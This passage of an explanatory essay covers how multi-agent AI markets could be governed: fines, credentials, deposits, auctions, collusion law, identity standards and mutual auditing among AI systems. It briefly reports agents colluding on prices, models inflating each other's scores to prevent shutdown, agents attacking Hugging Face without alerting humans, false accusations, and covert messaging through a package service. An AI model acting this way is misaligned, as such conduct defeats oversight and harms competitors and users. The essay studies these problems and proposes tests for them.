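An enforced penalty would work differently, because it changes the payoffs. Suppose an attacker in the earlier shared-server example has to pay a fine F. Attacking a restrained rival would be worth 3 − F, compared with 4 for restraint, and attacking an aggressive one would be worth 2 − F, compared with 0 for restraint. If F is above 2, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the server's owner detects only half of all attacks, the fine has to exceed 4.

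Agents could use the same device to form a cartel. In the bidding example, Alder and Birch could agree that either pays a fine of more than 300 dollars for bidding high. Both would then bid low, at the wholesaler's expense. Whoever enforces contracts between agents therefore has to consider how those contracts affect people who didn't sign them.

### Rules between companies

A wholesaler that wants to enforce rules must know whose agents it is dealing with. It could issue Alder's agent a credential, a signed file that links the agent's cryptographic key to Alder and lists what the agent may do, such as bid up to 5,000 dollars a night. The agent signs each bid with its key. The ordering site then checks that the signature is valid, that the bid is within the limit and that Alder has not cancelled the credential. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) includes verifiable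 credentials in the infrastructure that agent markets need for trust.

Identifying agents makes other rules enforceable. A quota of 60 requests an hour does little to limit traffic if one agent can open ten accounts. But a credential shows only who is responsible for an agent, so a dishonest agent can have a valid one. Public identities can also help sellers collude, because sellers can see which competitor cut its price and punish it. A marketplace can avoid this by checking identities itself and hiding them from competitors.

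Agents with lasting identities can build reputations. Suppose Alder would gain 500 dollars if its agent broke a promise, and Alder's good record is worth 3,000 dollars in future trade. If the wholesaler detects one in four broken promises and detection destroys the record, Alder's expected loss is 750 dollars, so keeping the promise pays. But if Alder can open a new account for 100 dollars and trade on the same terms, the expected loss falls to 25 dollars.

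A deposit of more than 2,000 dollars would restore the deterrent, because with a one-in-four chance of detection, Alder's expected loss would exceed its 500-dollar gain. A large buyer would hardly notice a deposit of that size, but it might keep a small bicycle shop out of the market.

Deposits also give agents a reason to make false accusations, like those made on Microsoft's internal platform. A fair procedure would freeze the deposit, compare the complaint with the site's own logs, hear both principals and decide by a fixed date. If the wholesaler gave forfeited deposits to whoever complained, it would be paying agents to provoke their rivals. It could instead charge a small fee for each complaint, refunded if the complaint succeeds. Somebody still has to pay for the judge, and a ruling next week can only award compensation for gear sets that Birch bought tonight, not return them.

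Auctions can settle some conflicts between agents before they become disputes. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for different users. Each bids according to how much its user wants the booking. The assistant that gives way is paid in a currency for agents, which it can spend on requests that matter more to its user.

Economists have designed auctions that reward honest bids. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If a late-night slot on the wholesaler's server is worth 60 dollars to Alder and 40 to Birch, and each bids that amount, Alder wins and pays 40. Bidding 80 wouldn't change the price, and bidding below 40 would lose a slot worth having, so Alder's agent can't do better than bidding the true value. The server's owner receives the 40 dollars, whereas agents that compete by flooding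 a queue waste much of what they spend.

But if Alder pays Birch's agent to stay out, Alder pays nothing for the slot itself. Richer principals can also outbid poorer ones for everything they want. A marketplace could give each principal the same budget in a special currency, as long as nobody could top it up with ordinary money.

Equal budgets don't make agents equally skilled. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They also expect negotiation to keep getting faster, as share trading did, which would favour whoever can afford the most computing power. A marketplace could reduce the advantage of speed by collecting bids for a minute and then settling them together. Every buyer would wait up to a minute, which matters little for gear sets.

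### Controls that no single company can impose

On the open internet, Alder still has one strong control, which is to restrict its agent to a narrow task and to suppliers it knows. Reid and colleagues contrast this with sending out a general-purpose agent that takes part in polycentric governance, in which many separate bodies each set some of the rules. The narrow agent is safer, but it can't find cheaper suppliers unknown to Alder.

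Several important controls are beyond Alder's reach. It can't make strangers' agents carry credentials, limit the total traffic to a public website, or switch off an agent with no owner it can find. It can keep its own list of agents that broke their promises, but the list protects others only if they read and trust it.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for whole economies. They call an agent economy permeable if it and the human economy can affect each other. A separate currency for agents, with human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money, could keep a crash among agents from spreading to the human economy. But a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, since agents have to buy things that people want. No single actor controls how permeable the economy becomes, because that depends on everyone's combined choices. Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast, permeable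 agent economy to emerge by accident unless people coordinate to build something else.

Coordinating on a shared identity standard is hard because each company benefits only when others adopt it too. Suppose checking credentials costs a company 2 dollars per deal and saves 10 dollars in fraud, but only when the other side has a credential to check. Adopting the standard then saves money only if more than a fifth of the other agents carry a credential. Below that share, each company does better to wait, even though all would gain if everyone adopted the standard. A government or a large platform could push adoption past this threshold by requiring credentials from the agents it does business with.

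Companies that provide models, hosting and payments can each stop part of an agent's activity, as the provider of Kimi K2.5 did in *Agents of Chaos*. This is the closest thing to a shutdown on the open internet, which nobody can halt the way an exchange halted trading during the Flash Crash. However, relying on these companies gives a few private firms the power to decide which agents may operate and what they may write about.

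### Laws that already apply

Few laws mention agents that compete with each other, but several general ones bind the companies that deploy them.

| Binding law | What it does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in nearly every US state | Lets software agents form a contract even if no person reviewed it | Covers the parties to the contract, not bystanders |
| California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 | Stops a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously | The victim still has to prove what caused the harm |
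| The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, for products sold after 9 December 2026 | Treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence | Compensates individuals, not companies |
| Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU's main treaty | Prohibit competitors from agreeing on prices | Similar prices alone don't prove an agreement |
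| California's AB 325, in force since January 2026 | Restricts pricing software that several companies share and that uses competitors' data | Requires a conspiracy, or pressure on a company to adopt the recommended price |

Alder therefore can't disown a bid just because no employee saw it. If its agent wrecks Birch's ordering program, Birch would probably have to sue for negligence or under computer misuse law, because the EU directive would not compensate companies. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

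The Social Europe opinion article *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* argues that liability law depends on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, and that it fails when causes are spread over thousands of interactions. The argument is less convincing when one company runs all the agents. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI ran all of them, so their number did little to obscure who was responsible. Responsibility for the false accusations on Microsoft's platform would be harder to judge if they happened among strangers, because 42 agents acting for different people joined the thread. Courts sometimes let a victim recover full damages from any one of several wrongdoers. This helps the victim, but a person whose agent wrote one comment may reasonably object.

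Competition law covers explicit collusion between agents better than tacit collusion. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines state that a company can't avoid liability on the grounds that an algorithm set its prices. But if agents keep prices high without exchanging messages, as the full-history agents did in a study by Bichler and colleagues, a court might find no agreement to punish.

A regulator could instead restrict the design of pricing agents, for example by limiting the data they receive on rivals. Hiding a rival's price often made the agents in those experiments compete harder. But a seller that can't see competitors' prices can't respond to a discount by offering a better one, and public prices are hard to hide.

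Social Europe also objects that the EU's AI Act focuses on evaluating individual models, much as bank regulators before the financial crisis examined individual banks and neglected the financial system. This is a fair description of the Act's emphasis, but the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers of the most advanced models should consider. The weakness is that developers have few established tests for any of the three.

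### Official guidance on agent identity

Official work on identity and interaction was at an earlier stage in 2026. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme to develop technical standards and guidance for agents. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that the programme covers security, identity and interoperability (the ability of different companies' systems to work together).

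The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invited comments until 2 April. It proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The draft is not binding, but voluntary standards can gain force if a marketplace requires them for entry or a court treats them as evidence of reasonable care.

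Reid and colleagues say other controls depend on infrastructure that is still missing, including standards for agent identity. Their framework is not binding and makes no policy recommendations.

### Channels for cooperation and collusion

Many of these remedies need agents to communicate, and sellers can use the same channels to fix prices.

Developers also have commercial reasons to make agents better at working together. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach goals jointly. In September 2026, the company announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous maths problem in a few days. According to the article, such groups may be prone to groupthink, and outsiders' agents might be able to trick a model trained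 to collaborate into working against its own user.

Removing every communication channel would give up these benefits and might not work, since the agents in OpenAI's July tests turned a package service into a message board. A marketplace could instead offer a narrow channel and record its use. For example, it could let buyers' agents claim one of 16 time slots but not write freely. The agents could still use the slots as a code, with each slot standing for one of 16 prices. Assigning the slots at random would remove this signal but also prevent agents from choosing the slot that suits them.

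### Where to invest first

Researchers and commentators disagree about which remedies deserve the most effort. In a November 2026 essay for *Noema* magazine, Bariach and Law call for investing as much in the environment that agents share as in individual models. Social Europe's article supports a similar position, arguing that companies also respond to the rewards they face. A developer under pressure from markets and geopolitics may set the wrong goals for its agents, even if it knows how to make them follow goals faithfully.

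Others would put alignment first, with developers making each model reliably act as people intend. Rules depend on agents obeying them, and a capable agent may find a way around any lock or contract. On the open internet, nobody may be able to enforce the rules, whereas a developer can improve every copy of its model with one release. However, a well-aligned model that faithfully serves one party still has a reason to outbid another, and better alignment by one developer doesn't change a rival's model.

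For some problems, either approach works. In the earlier model of a spreading message, 40 readers per agent and an adoption rate of 4 per cent gave each adopter 1.6 successors on average. A platform could bring this below 1 by limiting each agent to 24 readers, and developers could do the same by lowering the adoption rate to 2.4 per cent. The choice then depends on which is cheaper and who is willing to pay. Other problems can be solved by only one of the approaches. A fixed share of computing power would have prevented the server overload whatever the agents' goals, but no queueing rule can stop an agent from lying to a supplier.

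The engineer Eric Drexler hopes instead that AI systems can check each other. In 2019 he argued that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services rather than one all-purpose agent. In 2022 he added that collusion among diverse systems is fragile, and people can make collusion harder by giving the systems different roles and incentives and limiting what they share. One system could then propose a plan while others look for faults in it.

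If three reviewing systems each miss a dangerous fault 20 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. If they are copies of one model and share the same blind spot, all three still miss it 20 per cent of the time.

Experiments so far give this hope mixed support. Models inflated each other's scores to prevent shutdowns, and no agent in the Hugging Face transcripts alerted a human. But nearly all of the Hugging Face agents ran on the same model and gained nothing by exposing each other, so their situation was far from the one Drexler has in mind. Agents with opposed interests did report each other in Vending-Bench Arena, although one complained about undercutting that it had started itself. Rivalry can therefore lead agents to report each other, but their reports may be dishonest, and rivalry can also lead to sabotage.

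Alder could test how well a rival check works for its own agents by planting known errors in the purchasing agent's records and asking another developer's model to audit them. It would reward the model for each error the model confirms. Some of the records should be clean, so that the test also reveals false accusations. Alder could then repeat the audit with a message channel open between the two agents and count how many errors go unreported.
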